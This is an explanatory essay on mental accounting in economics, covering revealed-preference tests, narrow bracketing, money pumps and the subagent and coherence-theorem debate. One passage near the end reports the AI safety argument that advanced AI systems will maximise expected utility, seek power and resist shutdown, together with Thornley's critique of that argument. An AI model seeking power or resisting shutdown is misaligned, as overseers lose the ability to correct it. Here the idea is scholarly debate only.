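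The other benchmark treats the enjoyment from each account as a single good with a price, like the £20 or £40 for a unit of enjoyment from films and concerts in the earlier example. It doesn't require utilities to add up. The purchases within each account must pass GARP, and so must the amounts of enjoyment and their prices. When each account holds only one good, this is the same as testing all the purchases together with GARP, so the woman fails again.

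Anyone who passes either benchmark also passes the test for separable accounts, and anyone who passes that test also passes the one for pure accounts. The strongest evidence for mental accounts would be a person whose purchases fail both rational benchmarks but pass the test for a sensible grouping, provided that test is hard to pass by luck. She would be choosing well within each account but dividing her money badly between them.

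### Budgets that leave no trace

Many people who keep separate budgets would not produce such evidence. If the woman who puts £64 in an envelope for food and £36 in one for entertainment keeps to these amounts every month, whatever happens to prices, she buys exactly what someone with a single budget of £100 and the utility function 64 ln(food) + 36 ln(entertainment) would buy. She therefore passes GARP every time, even though her real utility function is different and, at the original prices, her envelopes cost her £3.20 a month. The purchases of food and fun failed GARP only because the budgets changed between May and June.

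Burgh, Melo and Shum (2026), in *On the Optimality of Mental Accounting*, show how far this problem extends. They consider a rational consumer who revises her category budgets whenever prices change. Her response depends on her elasticity of substitution between categories. With an elasticity of 2, for instance, when food becomes 1% more expensive relative to entertainment, she buys about 2% less food relative to entertainment.

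Suppose she spends £80 of her £100 on food and its price doubles. If the elasticity is 2, the value implied by the envelope owner's real tastes, she cuts her food spending to about £67. If it is 0.5, she raises it to about £85. If it is exactly 1, she still spends £80, and Burgh and colleagues point out that nobody could distinguish her from a person with a rigid budget. So finding that a family always spends the same on food doesn't show that it keeps a food budget. Showing that would require knowing what the family would ideally spend, which an observer can't infer from its purchases.

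### How easily random spending passes

Passing GARP is also weak evidence of a single budget because the test is often easy to pass. If the woman in the food and fun example had divided her £100 at random each month, she would have failed only by spending less than a third on food in May and less than a third on fun in June. The chance of that is one in nine. Economists call the share of possible choices that pass a test its Selten area. Here it is 8/9, and a smaller area means a more demanding test.

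Crawford and Tian (2026) prove in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, when relative prices vary enough, this share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. A person fails GARP only if she spends much more on some goods than on others, in a pattern that happens to match the change in prices. When she spreads her money at random over many goods, these differences tend to average out, much as a long run of coin tosses rarely comes up nearly all heads.

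Crawford and Tian simulated random spending with about as much price variation as they found in grocery records from Denver. Over ten shopping periods, more than 90% of possible choices passed the test with nine goods, and 99.96% passed with 24. Adding periods makes the test only a little harder to pass. Even with 50 periods, 95% passed once there were 20 goods.

Grouping the goods makes the test much harder to pass. Crawford and Tian divided the 24 goods into equal groups and tested whether the choices fitted separable preferences under one budget.

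| Grouping of 24 goods | Pass the weak separability test | Pass the additive test |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups of eight | 73% | 66% |
| Six groups of four | 7% | 0.5% |

The test for weak separability required choices to pass GARP overall and within each group. Since almost everything passes overall, nearly all the failures occur within the groups, where the test is the same as Blow and Crawford's test for separable accounts. The figures of 73% and 7% are therefore close to the chance that random spending would pass as separable accounts. If a researcher named six accounts of four goods each in advance and a family passed, that would be good evidence that the family chose consistently inside each account.

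### Searching for the grouping

The evidence is much weaker if the researcher chooses a grouping after seeing the purchases. There are about 4.5 trillion ways to divide 24 goods into six groups of four. If random spending passes the consistency test for 7% of these groupings on average, it passes for about 300 billion of them. A researcher who can search them all will very probably find a grouping that passes, even if the person keeps no separate accounts.

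Blow and Crawford suggest choosing, from the groupings that pass, the one with the smallest Selten area. If any more demanding grouping passes, this rules out the empty explanation in which every good has its own account. However, it doesn't correct for the number of groupings tried. A researcher could do that by running the same search on random spending to see how small an area it usually finds, or by finding a grouping in one part of a family's record and testing it on the rest.

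The search is also a practical problem because the number of possible groupings grows quickly with the number of goods. A computer can still check all 115,975 groupings of 10 goods, or all 4,213,597 groupings of 12. For longer lists, Blow and Crawford propose starting from a sensible grouping, moving one good at a time to another account, and keeping the move that gives the most demanding grouping that still passes. They stop when no single move improves the result. A good starting point makes the search less likely to end with an absurd grouping, such as one that puts bread and films in the same account. But the method can miss a suitable grouping several moves away, so finding nothing does not refute mental accounting.

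Even with a known grouping, some of the tests are hard to compute. Echenique (2014), in *Testing for separability is hard*, proves that deciding whether purchases fit separable preferences under one budget is NP-complete, even with nine goods. So if P ≠ NP, no method can be fast for every large set of purchases. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2015), in *Revealed Preference Tests for Weak Separability*, developed a workable method based on integer programming and applied it to Spanish household data. Testing for separate accounts is easier once the grouping is known, because a researcher only has to run GARP on each account and doesn't have to check whether the split between them makes sense.

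### What remains untested

Blow and Crawford derive their tests but do not apply them to data. Pretnar and colleagues estimated people's category budgets from bank records, but they assumed that utility was logarithmic. If that is wrong, they may have mistaken an ordinary taste for a fixed budget. Blow and Crawford's conditions avoid this risk because they allow any concave utility function.

The tests also make other assumptions that real budgets may not meet. Every account has to cover the same period as the data, so the tests may wrongly reject a person who budgets weekly for food and monthly for clothes. Each good also has to stay in one account. Someone who counts a restaurant meal as food in one month and as entertainment in the next breaks this rule, although they may be watching both budgets closely. But the budget limits can change by any amount from month to month, which makes the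 tests easier to pass. The woman's food budget had to rise from £20 to £80 in a single month to explain her purchases, and the inequalities allow such a jump.

A researcher who knew the accounts in advance could avoid most of these problems. Ellis and Freeman describe mental budgeting as broad bracketing within categories and narrow bracketing across them, and suggest that their methods could test this if someone specified the categories. Money-management apps, like the British one that Lukas and Howard studied, can record the categories people choose and the limits they set. With price data as well, a researcher could check whether people choose consistently within the accounts they say they keep, and whether a pound is worth the same to them in each account.

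## How inconsistency across accounts can be exploited

If a pound is worth more to someone in one account than in another, an outsider may be able to profit from the difference. A person is exploitable if she would accept, one by one, a set of offers that together are certain to leave her worse off. Economists call such a set a money pump or a Dutch book. People who keep no budgets can be exploited in the same way if they make their decisions one at a time.

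### Two prices for the same risk

Tversky and Kahneman's dominated pair of choices depends on people avoiding risk when facing gains and seeking it when facing losses. Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that a much smaller irregularity is enough to produce such a pair. They use the risk premium, the amount a person would give up on average to avoid a gamble's risk, which equals the gamble's average payoff minus its certainty equivalent.

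Their first proposition concerns a narrow bracketer who prefers more money to less. If adding the same sum to every outcome of a gamble changes her risk premium by more than some amount δ, then there is a pair of choices, each between a gamble and a sure sum, in which she picks a combination worse by δ than another available to her.

The proof gives a method for finding the two choices. Suppose a woman judges each gamble by itself and values a prize at the square root of its amount.

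| Gamble, with even chances | Average payoff | Certainty equivalent | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 or £100 | £50 | £25 | £25 |
| £300 or £400 | £350 | £348.20 | £1.80 |

The second gamble is the first with £300 added to each outcome. An outsider offers her a choice between the first gamble and £26, and she takes the £26. He also offers her a choice between the second gamble and £348, and she takes the gamble. Together, her choices give her an even chance of £326 or £426. The opposite choices would have given her an even chance of £348 or £448, which is £22 more either way.

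She gave up £24 on average to avoid the first risk, then refused to give up £2 to avoid an identical one. Every outcome is a gain and she dislikes risk in both choices, so neither loss aversion nor a taste for gambling is necessary to explain the mistake.

So far she has only missed a better combination, and she is still richer than before. But the outsider can use the same valuations to take money from her. Suppose she already owns £348 in cash and a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads. He buys the ticket for £26, then sells her another ticket on the same toss for £348, which pays £400 on heads and £300 on tails. Before these trades, she would have ended up with £448 on heads or £348 on tails. Now she will have £426 or £326, so he makes £22 whichever way the coin lands.

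Rabin and Weizsäcker's proposition holds even when the two gambles depend on different events. With separate tosses, her prospects are still £22 worse, but the outsider takes some risk and makes £22 only on average.

### Who escapes

Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with CARA preferences (constant absolute risk aversion) are safe from the first proposition. Their utility function has the form

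u(x) = a − b·exp(−rx),

where r measures how cautious they are. Adding a sum s to every outcome multiplies exp(−rx) by the same number, exp(−rs), in each case. The certainty equivalent therefore rises by exactly s and the risk premium stays the same. If r is 0.01, the woman values the first gamble at £38 and the second at £338, and would give up £12 to avoid either. Risk neutrality is the limiting case, with a premium of zero.

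A person with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) can bracket narrowly without harm when her risks are unrelated, because considering them together would not change her choices. She is still vulnerable when they are related. Suppose she is offered £40 or a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads, and separately £40 or a ticket that pays £100 if the same toss lands tails. She values each ticket at £38, so she takes the cash twice and gets £80, when the two tickets together would have paid £100 for certain. According to Rabin and Weizsäcker, a result by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that only a risk-neutral narrow bracketer is safe from every scheme of this kind.

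Few economists think constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) describes people well, since it implies that a millionaire would pay as much to avoid a £100 gamble as someone with £1,000. Studies usually find that people become less cautious about a given gamble when they start with more money. But Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that most of these studies ignore participants' money outside the experiment, so the studies' estimates already assume some narrow bracketing.

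### How much a narrow bracketer can lose

The second proposition links the size of the loss to how far a person's preferences are from CARA. Imagine plotting her utility function v over some range of gains and losses, then laying the best-fitting CARA curve on top. At each level of utility y, the two curves may disagree about how much money it takes to reach that level. The distance K is the largest such disagreement under the best fit:

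K = min over CARA functions C of max over y of |v⁻¹(y) − C⁻¹(y)|.

(Strictly, the minimum may be approached without being reached.) Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that an outsider can use a single pair of choices, with payoffs only in that range, to make her lose an amount as close to K as he likes. The largest possible loss is therefore at least K, and a better-designed pair might cost her more.

The proof starts from the fact that the best-fitting CARA curve must be K away from hers in at least four places, alternately to the left and to the right. With fewer, shifting or bending the curve slightly would improve the fit. Rabin and Weizsäcker use these places to construct a gamble whose risk premium changes by at least K as it moves along the range. The method from the first proposition then produces the loss.

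For the utility function Rabin and Weizsäcker fitted to their American survey, K is about $183 over a range from a loss of $1,550 to a gain of $2,500. The dominated choices in the survey cost people only $10 to $75 on average. The $183 figure is based on choices about imaginary money and assumes that everyone has the same tastes, so it only roughly estimates what a well-informed outsider could take. K grows as the range widens, without limit for most utility functions that economists use. But Rabin and Weizsäcker concede that people are less likely to bracket narrowly when the sums are very large.

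Rabin and Weizsäcker's third proposition is about a partial-narrow bracketer, who gives only part of the weight, α, to how each choice looks by itself. They prove that if her utility function is smooth and not CARA, then for any α above zero there is some pair of choices in which she picks a dominated combination.

To see why, suppose she has £100 from one choice and £300 from another, and each could expose her to an even chance of gaining or losing £10. Either risk has the same effect on her total of £400, so her concern for the total gives her no reason to pay more to avoid one than the other. Her narrow concern does, because a £10 loss looks worse next to £100 than next to £300. However small its weight, nothing offsets it. With logarithmic utility, she would give up approximately these amounts:

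| Weight on separate results (α) | To avoid the risk to £100 | To avoid the risk to £300 | Most she can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50p | 17p | 33p |
| 0.1 | 24p | 13p | 11p |
| 0.01 | 14p | 12.6p | 1.4p |

In the middle row, an outsider could offer to remove the first risk for 23p and the second for 14p. She would accept the first offer and refuse the second, losing 9p. A slight tendency to bracket narrowly therefore makes her exploitable in principle, though the gain is hardly worth pursuing when the stakes are this small.

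### Attempts to exploit people

In all these examples the woman puts different prices on the same thing. In *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers*, a later version of their study of work choices, Fallucchi and Kaufmann prove that an observer can distinguish narrow from broad bracketing if and only if the person would pay more for some bundle in one choice than in another. Someone can then engage in arbitrage, buying the bundle from her at the lower price and simultaneously selling it to her at the higher one.

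In one decoding experiment, people wanted an average of $2.31 to do 15 sequences when they had no other work, and $2.88 to do 15 more when they saw the totals. Suppose a narrow bracketer has both valuations and an employer makes her two offers together. The first shows no existing work and pays her $2.40 to do 15 sequences. The second shows 30 sequences already assigned and lets her pay $2.80 to drop 15. Each offer looks worthwhile on its own, but if she accepts both, she still does 30 sequences and is 40 cents poorer.

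Fallucchi and Kaufmann then tried to arbitrage their participants directly, using three sources of price differences.

| Source of the price difference | Classified as narrow | Classified as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Varying amounts of money | 50.3% | 14.6% |
| Violations of expected utility | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Violations of the weak axiom of revealed preference | 26.3% | 38.1% |

Under the weak axiom, a person who chooses A when B is available never chooses B when A is available. In the first row, the remaining 35% of participants fitted neither description.

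Half the participants behaved like narrow bracketers when the amount of money varied, but far fewer did when the scheme relied on the other two inconsistencies. To exploit someone, an outsider therefore has to know which kind of mistake that person makes. The rate of narrow bracketing in one experiment poorly predicts how many people would fall for a different scheme.

People also fail to take arbitrage profits that others offer them. Suppose an experimenter offers someone either $100 today or $110 in a month, and she can borrow from her bank at 1% a month. If she considers the offer and the loan together, she should wait for the $110 even if she needs the money now, because she can borrow $100 and repay $101. *Arbitrage or Narrow Bracketing?* describes a test in which experimenters made every payment by instant bank transfer, so that this kind of arbitrage was easy. Participants' choices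 were still inconsistent with arbitrage. They seem to have considered the experimenter's offers separately from the interest rates available elsewhere.

### The money-pump index

A person's past purchases can also show how much an outsider could have made from her. The woman who bought food and fun spent £100 in May and £100 in June, although in each month the other month's basket would have cost only £80. Suppose her purchases and the prices repeat every year, and the goods can be stored. A trader could buy June's basket in May for £80 and sell it to her in June for £100. He could also buy May's basket in June for £80 and sell it to her the following May for £100. He would make £40 on sales of £200.

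Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, turn this profit into an index by dividing it by total spending. For two months it is

[p₁·(q₁ − q₂) + p₂·(q₂ − q₁)] / (p₁·q₁ + p₂·q₂),

where p stands for prices and q for baskets. Her index is (20 + 20)/200, or 20%. For a longer chain of contradictory purchases, the formula adds up the excess cost at each step in the same way.

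Echenique and colleagues treat the trader as fictional. He would not make the woman poorer, since she pays him what she would have paid the shops. The £40 is what she could have saved by buying the same two baskets in the opposite months. If she cares only about the total number of items, she would have been equally happy with either basket.

An older measure, Afriat's efficiency index, measures how much of each month's budget an observer has to disregard before the contradiction disappears. For the woman's purchases this is also 20%. The two measures can differ because Afriat's depends on the month in which buying the other month's basket would have saved her the least. If May's basket had cost £99 in June instead of £80, an observer would have to disregard only 1% of her budget, but the money-pump index would be 10.5%.

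Echenique and colleagues calculated their index for 494 American households, using two years of supermarket records from the early 1990s. At least one GARP violation appeared in 396 of the households, but the typical violation was worth about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 for a household that spent the average $213 a month. The figures were higher for older, poorer and less educated households. Echenique and colleagues checked only chains of up to four periods, because 26 four-week periods allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ chains. In a comment published under the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2013) proposed using each household's largest and smallest index, because a computer can find these quickly.

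Even the 6% may exaggerate people's inconsistency. The records contained shelf prices, but shoppers who used coupons paid less, and Echenique and colleagues could not rule out that such errors explained all the violations. Their test rarely rejects rationality, so its failure to do so here is weak evidence that the households were consistent. The test also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period, which would be false for a household whose food budget changed a lot.

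More importantly, the records cover only food. A household that spends carefully within its food budget could have a low index and still divide its money badly between food and everything else. The 6% is therefore weak evidence of how much an outsider could make by trading between a person's accounts.

### Charging to move money between accounts

Whether an outsider can profit from a person's separate budgets depends on how easily that person can move money between them. Suppose a man sets aside £70 a month for clothes and £30 for books, and his utility is ln(clothes) + ln(books). The last pound adds 1/70 of a unit of utility in the clothes account and 1/30 in the book account, so a pound for books is worth 2.33 times as much to him as a pound for clothes. The best split would be £50 each.

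Now suppose he can move money, but every £1 that reaches the book account costs him £1.50 from the clothes account. This could happen if his clothes money were store credit that he could resell only at a discount. He will keep moving money until a pound for books is worth 1.5 times as much as a pound for clothes. If he takes out £x, that point comes when

70 − x = 1.5 × (30 + x/1.5),

so x is £12.50. He ends up with £57.50 for clothes and £38.33 for books, and loses £4.17 on the way.

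A trader who can move the money more cheaply than the man can keep part of the difference. If the trader charges £1.40 for each £1, the man gives him £14 from the clothes account for £10 in the book account, and the trader makes £4. The man is better off than if he had moved the money himself or left it alone. He is worse off only compared with someone who would have moved £20 for nothing.

A trader without competitors could make more from an all-or-nothing offer. If the man could not move money himself, the trader could charge him up to £8.35 before he preferred to keep his £70 and £30. But he can move it at £1.50 for each £1, so he would refuse any offer that left him worse off than doing that, and the trader could make at most £6.10.

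The trader who charges £1.40 can't make more by reversing the trade, because the man would now want at least £1.40 of clothes money for £1 of his book money. But if the man resets his budgets to £70 and £30 every month, the gap returns each time and the trader can make £48 a year. If the budget that was too tight changed from month to month, as it did with the woman's food and fun budgets, a trader could charge him for moving money one way in May and the other way in June.

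If the man can relabel his purchases, as the woman with the envelopes did, he doesn't need a trader. But sellers can influence how he labels a purchase. Suppose a bookshop sells a canvas bag that is worth 0.2 units of utility to him. He would pay up to £5.44 for it from his book account, but up to £12.69 if he thought of it as clothing. With a single well-divided budget, his limit would be £9.52. A seller who knew he had more to spare for clothing would describe the bag as clothing.

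If his limits are hard, a pound for books is still worth 2.33 times as much to him as a pound for clothes, but he won't pay anyone to move money. A hard limit also protects him from bad deals within an account. If he bets with his book money, he can lose at most £30 a month, however poor the odds. How much an outsider can charge for each pound therefore depends on the gap in value between accounts, but the limits restrict how many pounds the outsider can reach.

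### Borrowing while holding savings

Lenders can profit when people treat their savings and debts as separate accounts. Abigail Sussman and Rourke O'Brien reported in 2016 that people may borrow at high interest to avoid spending savings they have set aside for a responsible purpose, such as a child's education. The label makes them feel guilty about using the money, even in an emergency. Encouraging people to earmark their savings may therefore push some of them into expensive debt.

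Suppose a woman needs $2,000 for a car repair and has more than that in an education fund earning 2% a year. If she uses a credit card that charges 20% and repays nothing for a year, keeping the fund intact costs her $360. Repaying the card in equal monthly instalments reduces that cost to a little under $200.

Like the couple who borrowed to buy a car, she may not trust herself to pay back money taken from her own savings. If she would probably have stopped repaying after two months, the interest buys a commitment she can't easily provide for herself. If she would have repaid the fund anyway, she loses almost $200 for nothing. Her bank statements would look the same in both cases, so we can't infer from people holding savings and debt together how many of them are making a mistake.

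### Whether competition protects people

Rabin and Weizsäcker point out that if a narrow bracketer makes many varied decisions, a single dominated pair among them is enough to make her overall combination dominated. How much she loses depends partly on whether the people who trade with her have to compete. Rabin and Weizsäcker did not investigate whether dominated pairs arise naturally, or whether businesses want to create them and can.

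Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example of present bias. A woman has 3 units of consumption for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. Her utility each day is the logarithm of what she consumes, and she always gives future days half the weight of the present one. She also wrongly believes that tomorrow she will care equally about the last two days.

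| Units for days one, two and three | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After a trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After a trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On day one, a consumer wants to split her consumption equally between days two and three, and a lone trader charges her to arrange this. On day two, she wants to consume more that day, and he charges her again to reverse most of the first trade. She ends up with less on every day. When traders compete, they have to exchange units one for one, so she changes her mind and returns to her original allocation without losing anything. If she had foreseen her change of mind, even the lone trader could not have profited from her.

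Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no one whose utility is a sum over periods makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with (a Dutch book). This holds whatever weights she gives the periods and whatever she believes about her own future behaviour. An earlier version with the same title (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) concludes that Dutch books are plausible when trading is costly, but only if people are wrong about how they will behave later.

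Competition would also help in the earlier examples, although the theorem was not designed for mental accounts. If several traders offered to move the man's clothes money, the price would fall towards £1 for each £1, and he could reach £50 in each account at almost no cost. If several buyers who did not mind risk wanted the woman's first coin ticket, they would bid the price up from £26 to nearly £50.

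A person who avoids a Dutch book can still end up with a bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, a woman with the same present bias starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days, and competitive trading leads her to consume 3, 2 and 1. Her total is unchanged and nobody has taken anything from her, but by her own valuation on each of the three days, she would have been better off if she had been unable to trade. This is true even if she foresees her behaviour perfectly, because on day one she knows that she will overspend on day two whatever she does. She would benefit more from a savings account she could not touch than from being able to move the money between days at a fair price.

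*How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* defends markets on the different ground that competition gives people the greatest opportunity to get what they want, because it lets a person's successive selves trade voluntarily. This is compatible with Laibson's example, where every self could trade but disliked the outcome. The disagreement is about whether to judge a market by the opportunities it provides or by how well off people end up.

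People can also be exploited through markets. Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who decide whether to buy a lottery ticket by asking one earlier buyer how it went. If a £1 ticket pays £1.50 half the time, buyers lose 25p on average, but about half of the people who ask will hear from a winner and buy one. They show that such people can lose money by speculating in an asset with no value of its own. The 2006 working paper, *Money pumps in the market*, adds that the market limits how much they can lose. Learning too much from one person's luck is a different mistake from keeping separate accounts, but the model shows that people can be exploited in an ordinary market without a dishonest trader.

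Competition helps buyers least when they overlook part of a price. Laibson describes an experiment in which Hossain and Morgan randomly varied the postage charge in 80 eBay auctions. The seller received an average of $7.54 when postage was free and $10.14, including postage, when it was $3.99. Bidders who counted postage as part of the price would have bid $3.99 less, leaving the seller's total unchanged. They bid only about $1.39 less, as if they had put most of the postage in a separate account or in none.

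In a later study of 76 iPod auctions, Brown, Hossain and Morgan estimated that an extra dollar of postage raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared only at the checkout and by 66 cents when it appeared at the top of the page. Revenue rose even when the postage was displayed at the top, so some bidders apparently saw it and still gave it too little weight.

A buyer who compares printers by their price alone brackets narrowly, and a manufacturer can profit by selling the printer cheaply and charging a lot for the ink. Laibson priced an HP printer at $29.99 and calculated that printing 500 pages a month for four years would cost another $2,400. In one study, only 3% of buyers said they had known the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer.

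A competitor may not win customers by revealing such charges, as Xavier Gabaix and Laibson showed in 2006. Suppose an account costs a bank £60 a year to run, and half its customers pay £80 in fees that they did not foresee. Competition drives the basic price down to £20, at which the bank just covers its costs. Customers who overlook the fees pay £100 in total. Those who know about the fees pay £20 and go to £10 worth of trouble to avoid them. If a rival explained all this and offered an account for £60 with no fees, the customers it educated would do better to stay with their bank and avoid the fees.

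## Whether an agent with separate budgets has one goal

The man who gives a trader £14 of clothes money for £10 of book money may have a single goal, since the utility function ln(clothes) + ln(books) covers everything he wants. But the trader could equally well see him as two people, a clothes buyer and a book buyer who need a broker because they don't trust each other. If he set his spending limits because he tends to overspend, it may be more accurate to describe one part of him as restraining another.

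### Three descriptions of the same purchases

All three descriptions also fit the woman who keeps £64 for food and £36 for entertainment:

- One goal with limits: she wants as much utility as possible from food and entertainment together, and the two limits restrict how she can get it.
- A goal for each account: she buys the best food she can for £64 and the best entertainment she can for £36. An allocator, which may be no more than a habit, fixes the two amounts.
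- A planner and a doer: the planner sets the limits to protect her savings, and the doer, who would rather spend now, buys the best things within them.

In an ordinary month, these descriptions imply the same purchases. They differ in how she should respond if someone offers to change the limits.

| What happens | One goal with limits | A goal for each account | Planner and doer |
|---|---|---|---|
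| A month ahead, she can arrange to move money freely | Accepts | Refuses, because one account would get less | Refuses if the limits hold down her spending |
| She gets the same offer when she is tempted | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| She can pay to make the limits harder to break | Not interested | Not interested | May pay |

A record of purchases is less informative than these offers. Blow and Crawford point out that their model of separable accounts would exactly fit the purchases of a household in which each member was solely responsible for buying certain goods. An observer who saw only the purchases could not tell such a couple from one person with two accounts.

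Galperti notes that the planner-doer model also fits a family whose members are each consistent over time but differ in patience. Suppose one partner counts each year at 90% of the year before, the other counts it at 50%, and they average their views. Today they give next year a weight of 0.70 and the year after 0.53, so the later year counts 76% as much as the earlier one. When next year comes, the later year will count only 70% as much, so the couple will seem to have a present bias that neither partner has.

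### When an allocator amounts to one goal

If an allocator always divides money to maximise some fixed function of each account's result, the arrangement has one utility function. The function need not be a sum. For example, an allocator who always helps whichever account is doing worse is maximising the smaller of the two results. Blow and Crawford's rational benchmarks test for a single function, and in the additive case they do so by requiring a common shadow price.

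An agent does not act as if it had one goal if the way it divides its money depends on its history. Suppose a woman has an entertainment budget of £36 and another budget of £64. She takes every cut in income out of entertainment and divides every increase equally between the two. If her income falls from £100 to £80 for a month and then recovers, her entertainment budget falls to £16 and then rises to £26, while the other stays at £64 and then rises to £74. She ends with the same income and prices as she started with but divides her money differently. No utility function with a single best basket for each combination of income and prices could lead to both choices, even though she follows a clear rule at each step.

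### A committee with vetoes

*Why Subagents?* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, offers a way to describe agents with separate budgets. Its example is someone who prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to a plain one, and a pizza with both to either, but who will never swap one topping for the other. Nobody can exploit this person by trading in circles, because the preferences contain no cycle. But no ordinary utility function describes these preferences. If the two toppings had equal utility, a small payment would persuade the person to swap.

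A committee of two would behave the same way if one member wanted pepperoni, the other wanted mushrooms, and every change needed the consent of both. Wentworth argues that, when the number of options is finite, some such committee can represent any preferences that contain no cycles. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two in the pizza example.

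The argument extends to choices that depend on history. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, which has no utility function because its behaviour depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. Two markets with the same prices can hold different portfolios if different traders got rich in the past. Wentworth calls a variable like this wealth distribution "hidden state". For the woman who shares out increases equally, the hidden state is last month's budget.

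One reader worried that such a theorem would be of little interest if a committee could represent any behaviour. In a comment on *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that most possible patterns of behaviour contain cycles, so a committee cannot represent them. Wentworth also conceded that an agent can behave like a committee without containing one, but conjectured that evolution would tend to produce real subagents. If each subagent has consistent preferences, a mutation that changes one of them cannot create a cycle, whereas a mutation in another design easily could. This conjecture is speculative, and the original argument covers only choices without uncertainty.

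If we model a person with separate budgets as a group whose members can each veto a choice, the veto works like a hard limit on moving money between budgets. Moving a pound from food to entertainment always leaves less for food, so a member who cares only about food would block the move, however much entertainment the pound could buy.

### Whether the parts will merge

Wentworth later changed his position. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, had objected that the members of a committee would make deals with each other until they acted as one. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets and optimization* retells that conversation. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) develops the objection with an example in which two people, John and David, have to share a pizza. David gets 1 unit of utility from mushroom, 2 from pepperoni and 3 from anchovy. John gets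 2 from mushroom, 3 from pepperoni and 1 from anchovy.

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but their vetoes can keep them from getting it. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni.

Suppose they start with mushroom on half of all days and anchovy on the other half. Someone offers them pepperoni on every anchovy day but offers them anchovy on only a fifth of mushroom days.

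| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average utility | John's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Both give up these vetoes | 40% | 10% | 50% | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| John gives up his, and David has a 20% chance of losing his | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

David would lose by giving up his veto outright, so Wentworth and Lorell propose a lottery, held when the two sign the contract. The odds keep the overall share of anchovy the same, so the only net change is from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want. A single utility function then describes the pair whatever the result. If David loses his veto, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he keeps it, they rank pepperoni and anchovy above mushroom but never swap one for the other, so an observer can treat those two toppings as tied.

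Wentworth and Lorell generalise this to any agent that prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete and argue that the agent can always do better by its own standards if it commits to filling in the missing preferences. Preferences that are not strongly incomplete already fit a utility function. They conclude that an agent that avoids dominated strategies will maximise utility.

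Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as an intuitive sketch and list several weak points. The argument assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely and that bargaining doesn't break down. It also assumes that the two plan ahead when they sign, although they think only about the pizza in front of them when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that a designer, or evolution, might do the planning for an agent that can't.

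### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley had already attacked the premise behind this debate in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety often cite for the claim that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms, but not that an agent who breaks an axiom will lose anything. The writers who cite these theorems infer that advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility, and many add that such systems are likely to seek power and resist being shut down.

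One of the axioms, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that can persist when one option is slightly improved. For example, a person who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. If the person were indifferent, as they might be between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot would make them prefer it.

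Such a person could be exploited through a series of swaps. She might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. But her preferences don't require her to make either swap. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, she would then refuse the egg alone. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows what offers are coming, this policy protects her from every such scheme without ever making her act against a preference.

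The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) and argues that sticking resolutely to an earlier plan is a poor way to avoid exploitation. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley's policy is also less demanding than full resoluteness, which can require people to act against their present preferences.

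Wentworth and Lorell's argument requires an agent to avoid missing gains as well as taking losses. If the woman starts with the egg alone and refuses to swap it for the album, she may miss a chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid both losses and missed gains. At each step, the agent chooses any plan it now finds acceptable, except those that were worse at an earlier step than another plan it now finds acceptable. The proof covers uncertain outcomes as well as certain ones.

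Petersen also asks whether the agent will gradually fill the gaps by following this rule. It won't unless it meets options it had never considered, and even then only some gaps may close. Suppose an agent can rank any two meals and any two outings, but never a meal against an outing. However many choices it faces, there will always be at least two options it can only choose between arbitrarily.

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the problem to the start, since the agent picks a plan and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's reply distinguishes what an agent may choose from what it does choose. A hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water may walk towards either. Once it starts towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it preferred hay. A later paper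 by Petersen, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

Whether we can treat an agent with separate budgets as having one goal depends on what we want to know about it. Once it has chosen a plan, we can treat it this way to forecast its next move, but not to work out what it would have done with another plan or what it will do with options it cannot yet foresee.

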